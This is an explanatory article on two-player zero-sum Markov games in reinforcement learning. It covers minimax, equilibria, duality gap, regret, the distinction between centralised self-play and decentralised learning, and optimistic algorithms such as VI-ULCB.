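# Centralised self-play and decentralised learning in two-player zero-sum Markov games

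## What is a zero-sum Markov game, and what counts as solving it?

A two-player zero-sum Markov game models a contest that runs over several steps. At each step, both players see the current state of the game and choose an action. The two actions together determine a reward and the probability of each possible next state. One player tries to maximise the total reward and the other to minimise it, so whatever one gains the other loses. The model covers both turn-based games such as Go and games in which the players move simultaneously.

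Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, use zero-sum Markov games to study how a program can learn to beat an opponent who is also trying to win. In centralised learning, one coordinator sees what both players do and computes both strategies together. In decentralised learning, each player adjusts its own strategy from its own actions and rewards and the states it observes. Self-play, in which a program's designer sets how both sides learn, can be centralised or decentralised. Both kinds of learning have the same goal, which is defined using game theory.

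### Games with one step

In matching pennies, each player puts down a coin, heads or tails up. The *max-player* gets a reward of 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. The *min-player* tries to minimise that reward.

| | Min-player shows heads | Min-player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Max-player shows heads** | 1 | 0 |
| **Max-player shows tails** | 0 | 1 |

Neither player has a good fixed choice, because an opponent who knew that choice could always beat it. Players do better by mixing, which means choosing at random. If the max-player shows heads with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ against heads and $1-p$ against tails, and an opponent who knows $p$ will pick the side that gives the smaller reward. That smaller reward is largest at $p = 1/2$, where the max-player gets 1/2 whatever the opponent does. If the min-player also shows heads with probability 1/2, the max-player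 cannot get more than 1/2. These two guarantees are equal, so 1/2 is the *value* of the game.

John von Neumann proved in 1928, in a paper on parlor games that *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* places at the start of the field, that the guarantees always meet. A one-step game is a *matrix game*: a matrix $M$ lists the reward for each pair of actions. Write $x$ and $y$ for the two players' mixed strategies, that is, their probabilities over actions. The minimax theorem is then

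$$\max_x \min_y \; x^\top M y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^\top M y .$$

On the left the max-player commits to its probabilities and the min-player replies; on the right the order is reversed. The theorem shows that replying second gives no advantage, although one might expect it to, as lecture notes from Princeton University remark. This holds only when players commit to probabilities, since a player who had to commit to heads or tails in matching pennies would lose every time.

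### Games with several steps

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) defines the multi-step game as one played in *episodes* of $H$ steps, each starting in a fixed state $s_1$. The game has $S$ states, and the max-player has $A$ actions and the min-player has $B$. At step $h$, in state $s_h$, the players simultaneously choose actions $a_h$ and $b_h$. The reward $r_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the next state is drawn at random from a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h,a_h,b_h)$. If there is only one state and one step, this is a matrix game. If $B=1$, the min-player has no influence and the game is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent in reinforcement learning.

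Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and game theorists still call them stochastic games. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe them as the first general dynamic model of a game. Michael Littman brought them into reinforcement learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). Reinforcement learning theory at the time assumed a single learner in an environment that never changes, so it did not cover opponents who adapt. Littman thought of Markov games as an extension of MDPs, but he reports in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he later learned Shapley's results (1953) came before MDPs (1957).

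A *Markov policy* $\mu$ for the max-player gives the probability $\mu_h(a\mid s)$ of each action from the current state and step alone, ignoring how play got there. The min-player's policy $\nu$ works the same way. The *value function* of a pair of policies is the expected reward from step $h$ onwards:

$$V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}(s_{h'},a_{h'},b_{h'}) \;\Big|\; s_h=s\Big].$$

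Its companion $Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b)$ is the same expectation when the players start by taking actions $a$ and $b$ and follow their policies afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together, with $V_{H+1}^{\mu,\nu}=0$:

$$Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b) = r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\mu,\nu}(s'), \qquad V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)=\sum_{a,b}\mu_h(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h^{\mu,\nu}(s,a,b).$$

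Now fix the max-player's policy. The min-player then faces an ordinary MDP, since (as Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, points out) an opponent with a fixed policy is just part of the environment. The policy that does best in that MDP is the min-player's *best response*. A dagger marks the player who best-responds:

$$V_1^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1)=\min_\nu V_1^{\mu,\nu}(s_1), \qquad V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)=\max_\mu V_1^{\mu,\nu}(s_1).$$

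A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair $(\mu^\star,\nu^\star)$, each side randomising independently, in which each policy is a best response to the other. For all $\mu$ and $\nu$,

$$V_1^{\mu,\nu^\star}(s_1)\;\le\; V_1^{\mu^\star,\nu^\star}(s_1)\;\le\; V_1^{\mu^\star,\nu}(s_1).$$

The middle term is the value of the game, $V_1^\star(s_1)$.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Von Neumann's theorem does not directly apply to games with several steps. It relies on the reward being linear in each player's probabilities, and Bai and colleagues note that the value function of a Markov game generally is not. Over several steps, the value depends on products of a player's own earlier and later probabilities.

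*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) avoids this problem by solving one matrix game per state. The games have no fixed length, but each step has some chance of ending play. The method starts with any guess at the value of each state. In each state, it adds the expected guess for the next state to the immediate reward, solves the resulting matrix game, and takes that game's value as the new guess. If play continues with probability at most $1-\delta$, each round multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of guesses by at most $1-\delta$. The guesses therefore converge to the true values, and both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state.

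A fixed horizon $H$ makes things easier still, because the calculation can start at the last step and run backwards. Set $V_{H+1}^\star=0$ and, for $h=H,\dots,1$,

$$Q_h^\star(s,a,b)= r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^\star(s'), \qquad V_h^\star(s)=\operatorname{val}\big(Q_h^\star(s,\cdot,\cdot)\big),$$

where $\operatorname{val}$ is the value of a matrix game. Renault (2015), in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose every state has a value from step $h+1$ on. At step $h$ the max-player can play an optimal mix in the matrix game $Q_h^\star(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ and then play optimally from wherever it lands, which guarantees it at least $V_h^\star(s)$. The min-player can do the same and concede no more than $V_h^\star(s)$. So the guarantees meet at every step, and since both recipes use only the state and the step, Markov policies are enough for both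 players.

Littman explains that each of these matrix games can be solved as a linear programme, which finds the largest $v$ for which some mix of actions earns at least $v$ on average against each of the opponent's actions. In rock-paper-scissors, $v=0$ and the mix plays each action a third of the time.

The result that Markov policies suffice depends on both players knowing the length of the game. Renault's notes include a well-known example, the Big Match. At each step the max-player either waits or stops the game for good. If it stops, it earns 1 at every remaining step if the opponent played "left" at that moment, and 0 if the opponent played "right". While it waits, it earns 0 against left and 1 against right. For every known length, the value is 1/2 per step. But if the max-player does not know how long play will last, no Markov policy guarantees it anything above zero in the long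 run, and it needs a rule that reacts to how often the opponent has played each side.

Games in which the players alternate are simpler, because neither player has to guess at a simultaneous move and so an equilibrium exists in which nobody randomises. Go is an example. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) treats these games as Markov games in which the player whose turn it isn't has a single dummy action. Most of the difficulty of learning in Markov games comes from states that resemble matching pennies, where the players move simultaneously and the equilibrium requires them to randomise.

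### A worked example with two steps

Take a game with $H=2$ and two actions each. The first step pays nothing. If the players' first actions match, play moves to state $X$; otherwise it moves to state $Y$. The second step pays according to

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}.$$

Begin at the end. State $X$ is matching pennies, worth 1/2. In $Y$, a max-player who plays action 1 with probability $p$ earns $p$ against action 1 and $(1-p)/3$ against action 2. The two are equal at $p=1/4$, so $Y$ is worth 1/4. (The max-player uses its more lucrative action only a quarter of the time, because a min-player who expected it more often would steer clear of it.)

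Now put each state's value in place of the state. The first step becomes the matrix game

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\[2pt]\tfrac14&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the max-player mixes equally, it gets $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac38$ against either column. The min-player can hold the max-player to 3/8 by doing the same, so the value of the whole game is 3/8.

### Measuring how far a policy is from equilibrium

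No learning algorithm lands exactly on an equilibrium, so the theory needs a distance. The usual one is the *duality gap* of a pair $(\mu,\nu)$:

$$\operatorname{Gap}(\mu,\nu)=V_1^{\dagger,\nu}(s_1)-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}(s_1).$$

The duality gap of a policy pair $(\mu,\nu)$, $V_1^{\dagger,\nu}-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}$, is the sum of what the two players could each gain by switching to a best response, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. It is also the sum of $V_1^{\dagger,\nu}-V_1^\star$, the *exploitability* of $\nu$, and $V_1^\star-V_1^{\mu,\dagger}$, the exploitability of $\mu$. A policy's exploitability is how much worse than the value of the game it does against its worst-case opponent. A pair with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ is an *$\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium*.

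Suppose the max-player in the two-step game follows its equilibrium policy except that in $X$ it always plays action 1. A best-responding min-player always plays action 2 in $X$, so $X$ is now worth 0 to the max-player, while $Y$ is still worth 1/4. The max-player still mixes equally at the first step, so it reaches each state half the time and gets $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18$. Changing its first-step policy would not help, because the first-step matrix game, now with 0 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it, also has value 1/8. Paired with an equilibrium min-player, the policy that always plays action 1 in $X$ has a duality gap of $\tfrac38-\tfrac18=\tfrac14$.

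Yet the flaw does not lower the policy's payoff against that equilibrium opponent. The opponent mixes equally in $X$, so always playing action 1 there still earns 1/2, and the flawed policy earns the full 3/8. Good results against one opponent, even an equilibrium opponent, therefore do not rule out a large weakness.

Littman encountered this in a soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and ignores what the opponent does. The other two used his own method, minimax-Q, which estimates the value of each pair of actions, one per player, and solves a matrix game in every state. One policy of each type trained against a random player, the other against another learner of the same type. The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner did best against a hand-written opponent, winning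 76.3% of games, while the minimax-Q policies won about half. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new Q-learning challenger to beat it. Both Q-learning policies lost every game against their challengers, while the minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5%.

In a fair game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even against any opponent, so the minimax-Q policies had not reached equilibrium. Littman attributed the weaker one's result to too little training. The Q-learners failed because Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. A learned challenger gives only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, since it may miss weaknesses that a true best response would exploit. For a small game with known rules, one can compute the best response exactly.

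### Counting games

A learner starts without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities and has to learn them by playing. *Sample complexity* is the number of episodes it needs before it can, with high probability, output a pair of policies with a duality gap of at most $\varepsilon$. Practical systems need a great many episodes. Bai and colleagues give the example of the largest version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which trained on tens of millions of games over more than a month.

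Conventions vary. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the larger of the two players' gains from deviating, whereas the duality gap is their sum, so the two measures differ by at most a factor of two. They also require the guarantee to hold from every starting state, and they count calls to a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and pair of actions the learner chooses. Using a simulator makes a big difference because the learner never has to reach rarely visited states on its own.

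*Regret* measures something else: the reward a learner missed while it was learning. It means nothing until someone names the benchmark, and two are common. Suppose the players use policies $\mu^k$ and $\nu^k$ in episode $k$, and let $Z$ be the max-player's expected reward added up over all $K$ episodes. Its regret against the *best fixed policy in hindsight* is

$$\max_{\mu}\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{k\le K} V_1^{\mu,\nu^k}(s_1)\Big\}-Z,$$

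and its regret against the *value of the game* is

$$K\,V_1^\star(s_1)-Z.$$

The hindsight benchmark is the more demanding one. The equilibrium policy is one of the fixed policies it allows, and that policy earns at least $V_1^\star$ in every episode, so low regret in hindsight implies low regret against the value. The converse is false. If the opponent in matching pennies always shows heads, a max-player tossing a fair coin earns 1/2 per round and has no regret against the value, but always showing heads would earn 1/2 more per round.

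Papers on self-play often use "regret" for another quantity. Bai and Jin define it as the sum, over all episodes, of the duality gap of the policy pair played. This definition suits a designer who controls both sides, and it converts easily into sample complexity, since a pair picked uniformly at random from the $K$ episodes has an average gap of the sum divided by $K$. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) calls this sum the *cumulative duality gap*, which is less confusing.

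### Learning from one's own rewards

A player who learns alone may see only the reward of the action it took. *Adversarial bandit algorithms* need only this feedback and keep regret against the best fixed action low even if an adversary chooses the rewards. The standard algorithm estimates each action's total loss so far and plays each action with a probability that falls exponentially as its estimated loss rises.

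The difficulty is estimating the losses of actions the player did not take. The algorithm divides each observed loss by the probability of the action that produced it. If the player gave an action probability 0.1, played it and lost 1, the algorithm records a loss of 10 for that action and 0 for all the others. This estimate is ten times too large, but the player takes the action only one time in ten, so the estimates are right on average. With $A$ actions and $T$ rounds, regret grows at most on the order of $\sqrt{TA\log A}$. Regret per round therefore tends to zero, so the algorithm is called *no-regret*. A player who sees the loss of every action can reduce regret to about $\sqrt{T\log A}$.

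### From low regret to equilibrium

No-regret algorithms matter here because two of them, set against each other in a matrix game, find an equilibrium without either one aiming for it. Let the players use strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$ in rounds $t=1,\dots,T$, with averages $\bar x=\frac1T\sum_t x_t$ and $\bar y=\frac1T\sum_t y_t$. Their regrets against the best fixed strategy in hindsight are

$$R_{\max}=\max_x\sum_t x^\top M y_t-\sum_t x_t^\top M y_t,\qquad R_{\min}=\sum_t x_t^\top M y_t-\min_y\sum_t x_t^\top M y .$$

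Add the two, and the rewards the players actually received cancel. Since $x^\top M y$ is linear in each strategy, $\sum_t x^\top M y_t = T\,x^\top M\bar y$, and likewise for the other sum. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{T}=\max_x x^\top M\bar y-\min_y \bar x^\top M y=\operatorname{Gap}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

The duality gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the players' average regrets. If each player has a total regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, the average strategies have a duality gap of 0.02. Neither player needs to know $M$ or to see the other's strategy.

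The argument goes back to Freund and Schapire (1996), who used it in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* to give a new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. The gap of any pair of strategies is at least the difference between the two sides of the minimax equation, and that difference is never negative. Since no-regret play drives the gap to zero, the two sides must be equal.

How fast the gap shrinks depends on the algorithm. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$, the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) cites methods that reach order $\log(mn)/T$ in an $m\times n$ game when both players use them and see the expected payoff of every action. However, the same paper constructs, for any pair of learning rules, a payoff matrix on which, throughout an opening stretch of play, the two regrets sum to at least a third of the number of rounds played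 so far. By the identity above, the gap of the averages stays at 1/3 or more during that stretch.

In Markov games with several steps, efficient algorithms can't use this approach, because keeping regret low against an arbitrary opponent is believed to be computationally intractable.

### Average strategies and current strategies

Even in a matrix game, the averaging argument covers only the averages. Consider matching pennies with two players who each switch coins as soon as they lose a round:

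| Round | Max-player | Min-player | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 3 | tails | tails | 1 |
| 4 | tails | heads | 0 |

Round 5 repeats round 1. Over each cycle the max-player collects 2, and it would also have collected 2 by showing heads four times or tails four times, so its regret is zero. The min-player's regret is also zero. Each player shows heads half the time, so their average strategies form an exact equilibrium. But in every round both players use a deterministic strategy that a best response would beat completely, so the duality gap of the current pair is 1, the largest possible.

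"Switch when you lose" is not a no-regret algorithm, since an opponent who understood it could win every round. The example shows only that players can have zero regret and still cycle forever. This is possible because low regret against a fixed benchmark does not limit the sum of the current strategies' gaps. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) proves that this sum equals the two players' combined regret against a benchmark that changes every round, namely the best response to the opponent's current strategy. In the cycle above, that regret is 2 for each player, and the four gaps of 1 add up to 4. Whether the current strategies settle down depends on the algorithm.

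A theorem about learning in games must therefore specify which strategies it covers. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) measures the gap of the average strategies, the smallest gap among the pairs played so far, and the gap of the latest pair (the *last iterate*). In the four-round cycle, these gaps are 0, 1 and 1.

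## How does centralised self-play differ from decentralised learning?

Two no-regret learners can find an equilibrium of a matrix game without seeing each other's strategies. A designer who wants to solve a game can therefore either compute both policies together or let each player learn alone. Researchers use overlapping terms for these approaches, and "self-play" is the most confusing.

In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) treat self-play as a centralised method, in which one controller optimises both players' policies jointly. They list DeepMind's 2017 Go program among the successes of centralised learning. By contrast, in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) use "self-play" to mean that copies of a single-agent algorithm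 play each other, with each copy learning by itself. They cite the training of AlphaGo as a success of decentralised learning.

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses "self-play" for any setting in which the designer controls both players and wants good policies after as few episodes as possible. It contrasts this with the *online* setting, in which the designer controls only one player and judges it by its regret during play. "Centralised" and "decentralised" also need defining, because players who learn separately may still see each other's moves, exchange messages or agree on different roles.

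### Informed and unknown games

Tian and colleagues call a game *informed* if the player sees the opponent's action after each step, and *unknown* if it sees only the state and its own reward. In both cases, the player starts without knowing the transition probabilities.

In an informed game, a player can count how often each next state followed each pair of actions, and so estimate $P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)$. In an unknown game it cannot sort its observations by the opponent's action $b$. If the opponent follows a fixed policy $\nu$, the player's counts converge to

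$$\sum_b \nu_h(b\mid s)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a,b),$$

which blends the opponent's habits with the rules of the game. Longer play measures the blend more accurately but never separates its parts.

Suppose the opponent has two actions in some state, and the max-player sees play move to state $X$ in 30% of episodes and to $Y$ in the rest. One explanation is that the first action always leads to $X$, the second always leads to $Y$, and the opponent takes the first 30% of the time. Another is that both actions lead to $X$ with probability 0.3. If the two actions pay the same reward, both explanations fit the data perfectly for as long as the opponent keeps to its habits. But they imply very different games. If $X$ is worth 0 to the max-player and $Y$ is worth 1, the state is worth 0 under the first explanation, because the opponent could always choose $X$. Under the second it is worth 0.7. (Rewards that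 differed between the two actions might give the opponent's choice away, but a player can't count on that.)

A learner in an unknown game therefore cannot first estimate the rules and then solve the game. It needs a method that works without a model of the transitions, such as V-learning, which estimates the value of each state but not of pairs of actions.

Hidden actions can slow learning even in a matrix game, which has no transitions. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that when players see only their own rewards and their current policies must converge to equilibrium, no method can guarantee a root-mean-square duality gap that shrinks faster than order $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds. Players who saw each other's moves and kept trying every action could estimate the whole payoff matrix and reach about $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, these rates give gaps of 0.03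 and 0.001 after a million rounds. The average policies can reach about $T^{-1/2}$ even with hidden moves, so the slowdown applies to the current policies.

### What "uncoupled" means

Game theorists call a learning rule *uncoupled* if it limits what a player knows about the opponent, and the limits have become stricter over time. In the older sense, which *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) uses, players do not know their opponents' payoffs but observe their past behaviour. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) points out that this definition imposes no restriction in a two-player zero-sum game. The two players' payoffs differ only in sign, so a player who knows its own payoff table also knows the opponent's.

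Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*, proposed *strongly uncoupled* rules, under which a player initially knows neither its own payoff table nor the number of actions its opponent has. After each round, it learns what each of its own actions would have earned against the opponent's mixed strategy. Cai and colleagues' definition of "uncoupled" gives the player less information. It receives only the current state and the reward of the action it took, and the players cannot communicate or share random numbers. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, call a similar condition *radically uncoupled*.

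### Messages, shared random numbers and roles

Players who cannot see each other's actions may still coordinate in other ways. Cai and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that required players to tell each other the entropy of their policies (a measure of how random a policy is), and show that this exchange is unnecessary.

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) presents two algorithms in which each player sees only the state and its own action and reward. In one, the players send no messages but must share a source of random numbers. In the other, they exchange very short messages, and the number of exchanges grows logarithmically with the length of training.

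Some methods keep the players apart during training and connect them afterwards. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, give examples of how the amount of contact depends on the goal:

- To play an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, the players exchange nothing. Each one plays a mixture of its own past policies.
- To play a coarse correlated equilibrium (a joint distribution over the players' actions that no player gains by abandoning), they need one broadcast of a random seed. The seed makes all of them draw on the same past episodes, which correlates their actions.
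- To end up with Markov policies in a zero-sum game, each player must learn in which episode the opponent's value estimate last changed. In return, a player stores a single policy, where the basic method stores one for every episode. Jin and colleagues say that this variant is "not fully decentralized".

The players may also need different roles. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich prove a guarantee for policy gradient, a method in which each player repeatedly nudges its policy in the direction that improves its reward. The guarantee holds if one player learns much more slowly than the other, so the players must agree in advance which of them will be slower. They call a method *strongly independent* if it allows no coordination on differing roles, such as different learning rates or different amounts of random exploration. They left proving guarantees for strongly independent policy gradient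 methods as an open problem.

Two players can agree on roles with a single bit of information, and they may be able to get it from the game itself. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim suggest that both players act at random until some round has a non-zero payoff. The player with the positive payoff takes one role and their opponent takes the other. They always agree on the result because one player's gain is the other's loss. Strong independence excludes this procedure too, because its only purpose is to make the players different.

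### A ladder from joint control to a lone learner

These distinctions give five arrangements, from the most coordinated to the least:

| Arrangement | Opponent's actions | What the players have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint control | Visible | Everything, since one program computes both policies | A coordinator that solves a matrix game in every state |
| Same rule, run separately | Visible | The rule and all the data | Two of Littman's minimax-Q learners |
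| Uncoupled learning | Hidden | The rule, and possibly an agreement on roles | Policy gradient with a fast and a slow learner |
| Strong independence | Hidden | The rule, with no agreed roles | V-learning in a zero-sum game |
| One learner, arbitrary opponent | Visible or hidden | Nothing | The online setting |

In practice, joint control may be no different from each player running the same rule separately, if actions are visible. When both players see every state, action and reward, each can repeat the coordinator's whole calculation and take its own action from the result. They need shared random numbers only if the coordinator would have correlated their actions. When a Go program plays itself, both sides see every move and run the same rule, which helps to explain why researchers can class it as either centralised or decentralised.

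The first four arrangements are all self-play as Tian and colleagues use the term. A coordinator can simulate two independent learners, so it can achieve whatever they can. A lower bound on the number of episodes that a coordinator needs therefore also applies to independent learners.

In the online setting, Tian and colleagues show that achieving low regret against the best policy in hindsight can take a number of episodes exponential in $H$, so they aim instead for low regret against the value of the game. This ensures that the learner's average payoff is not far below that value, but not that the players are near equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, a player who tosses a fair coin has no regret against the value even when the opponent always shows heads, which is easy to beat.

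An algorithm designed for self-play may also need to change for the online setting. For the self-play version of V-learning, Tian and colleagues' bound on online regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, which makes it useless. They obtain a useful bound, of order $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ episodes, by giving more weight to recent experience. The self-play analysis relies on both players following the same algorithm, but an arbitrary opponent need not follow any.

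### The problem of defining "no communication"

Players who are banned from sending messages can still communicate, because each player's reward depends on what the other does. Fiegel and colleagues note that one player could pass bits of information to the other through an artificial choice of policies, so they call their definition of "uncoupled" a bit informal.

The players may not even need to signal to each other if a designer gives them a timetable. In a matrix game, for example, the min-player could play its first action for 1,000 rounds while the max-player tries each of its own actions in turn, then the min-player could move on to its second action, and so on. Each player knows from the timetable what its opponent is playing, without seeing the opponent's actions or receiving messages. It can therefore fill in the payoff matrix from its own rewards, solve the game and play its half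 of the equilibrium from then on. The method is uncoupled on a literal reading because each player uses only its own rewards.

The timetable also lets a player estimate transitions in an unknown game. A player that cannot predict its opponent's behaviour cannot separate the game's rules from the opponent's habits, but with a timetable it knows those habits.

Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim exclude such schemes by limiting memory. A player may store only a constant number of past strategies and payoff vectors (or running totals of them), which is meant to be too few to reconstruct the matrix. A player could still get around this limit by encoding the whole history of play in the digits of one very long number. Daskalakis et al. say that their own method does not cheat like this, but they do not try to define cheating formally.

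Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich adopt a similar limit for Markov games and say it is hard to make precise. They also apply it loosely, counting V-learning as independent learning even though its basic form has to remember its policies from every episode, far more than a constant number, to play its final policy.

To prove their lower bound, Fiegel and colleagues needed an exact condition, so they assume that nobody ever observes the max-player's actions. This does not disadvantage the max-player in their hard examples, because it already knows its optimal policy. The players could not avoid the bound by following a timetable, because that would keep the max-player far from equilibrium for long stretches, and the theorem concerns players whose current policies must converge.

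### Why choose one or the other?

Centralised learning suits a designer who has a simulator and controls both players, because there is no practical reason to hide anything from either. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich add that people typically use centralised methods when they know in advance how many players there are and whether they compete or cooperate. A two-player board game meets both conditions. Online methods suit a program that must keep learning after release, against opponents its designer does not control.

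One argument for decentralised learning is that it scales better. If each player has 100 actions, a coordinator that estimates a value for every pair of actions needs 10,000 entries per state and step, while a player who learns alone tracks only its own 100. The difference grows quickly with more players. Jin and colleagues point out that even ten players with ten actions each would be too many, since they would have ten billion joint actions. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, note that the computation in independent learning grows only linearly with the number of players, and that designers can often reuse software built for a single learner. Yorulmaz and colleagues add that limited bandwidth, delays or privacy concerns may make it impractical to collect everyone's data in one place.

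A player who learns alone also does not need to know who else is learning. Tian and colleagues observe that a player who sees only its own rewards cannot distinguish several opponents from one opponent with a very large set of actions. Their online guarantee therefore extends to games with many players, where the learner's long-run average reward is at least about what it could secure if all the others worked together against it.

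Even a designer with a simulator may prefer to let the players learn separately, because this can take fewer episodes. V-learning does not use the opponent's actions, and the number of episodes it needs grows with the larger of $A$ and $B$. For methods that estimate a value for every pair of actions, the number grows with $A\times B$.

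## How does a central coordinator learn an equilibrium from play?

A coordinator that sees both players' actions can estimate the rules of the game by counting the outcomes it observes, then solve the estimated game. Choosing what to play in the meantime is harder. Without a simulator, the coordinator learns only about the states it reaches and the action pairs it tries, and a wrong early estimate can lead it to avoid the pairs that would correct the estimate.

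With a single agent, the standard remedy is *optimism*. The agent estimates the value of each action, adds a bonus that shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ tries of that action, and takes the action with the highest total. Either the action is as good as its total, or its total falls with more tries and the agent switches to another.

### Two estimates for every pair of actions

With two players, a high estimate is optimistic for the max-player and pessimistic for the min-player. Bai and Jin therefore had the coordinator keep an upper estimate $\overline Q_h(s,a,b)$ and a lower estimate $\underline Q_h(s,a,b)$ for every state and pair of actions. Their algorithm, VI-ULCB (value iteration with upper and lower confidence bounds), makes a new plan before every episode. Like the calculation of $Q^\star$, it starts at the last step and runs backwards, but it uses the observed transition frequencies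 $\hat P_h$ and the observed rewards $\hat r_h$:

$$\overline Q_h=\min\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+\beta_t,\;H\},\qquad \underline Q_h=\max\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\beta_t,\;0\},\qquad \beta_t=c\sqrt{H^2S/t}.$$

$\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1}$ is the average of $\overline V_{h+1}$ over the next states seen so far, $t$ is the number of times the coordinator has tried that pair in that state and step, and $c$ is a constant. The bonuses and bounds below omit logarithmic factors. An untried pair keeps the widest possible range, from 0 to $H$.

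The max-player should be greedy with respect to $\overline Q$ and the min-player with respect to $\underline Q$. This isn't yet an algorithm, because the best row of a matrix depends on how the opponent chooses columns, and vice versa, so the two choices have to be made together.

Suppose the game is matching pennies, with only one step. The coordinator has tried three of the four pairs so often that their bonuses are negligible, but it has never tried tails against tails. With heads first, its estimates are

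$$\overline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \underline Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The max-player acts on the first matrix and the min-player on the second. Their payoffs no longer sum to zero, so this is a *general-sum* matrix game, even though the real game is zero-sum. VI-ULCB plays a Nash equilibrium of it. On the min-player's matrix, the min-player loses nothing by showing tails, but loses 1 by showing heads when the max-player also shows heads. In every Nash equilibrium the max-player therefore always shows tails, and the min-player shows tails at least half the time, so the coordinator plays the one pair it hasn't tried, tails-tails, at least half the time.

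VI-ULCB's upper estimate is, with high probability, at least as large as what a best-responding max-player could earn against the min-player's current policy $\nu^k$. The lower estimate has the mirror-image property for $\mu^k$. Hence

$$\operatorname{Gap}(\mu^k,\nu^k)=V_1^{\dagger,\nu^k}(s_1)-V_1^{\mu^k,\dagger}(s_1)\;\le\;\overline V_1^k(s_1)-\underline V_1^k(s_1).$$

The coordinator can compute the right-hand side from its own tables, so it has an upper bound on how exploitable its policies are without playing a strong opponent. Bai and Jin point out that this would fail if the estimates were only upper and lower bounds on the value of the game.

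This protection makes the bonus larger. The best response to $\nu^k$ depends on the data through $\nu^k$, so the coordinator can't treat the value function of that best response as fixed in advance when it bounds the error in $\hat P_h$. Bai and Jin instead bound the error for every value function at once, which puts an $S$ under the square root in $\beta_t$.

### Where the factor AB comes from

The number of episodes follows from adding up the bonuses. The difference $\overline V_1^k-\underline V_1^k$ is at most a constant times the sum of the bonuses along the path of episode $k$, plus random fluctuations that matter less. So consider one step $h$ over all $K$ episodes. If the coordinator visits a particular state and pair $N$ times, the bonuses there add up to a multiple of

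$$1+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}+\dots+\tfrac1{\sqrt N}\le 2\sqrt N .$$

There are $SAB$ combinations of state and pair, and their visits add up to $K$. The sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives

$$\sum_{s,a,b}\sqrt{N(s,a,b)}\le\sqrt{SAB\,K}.$$

This step, usually called the pigeonhole argument, introduces the factor $AB$ into the bound. Each pair of actions has its own counter, so each pair's bonus must shrink separately.

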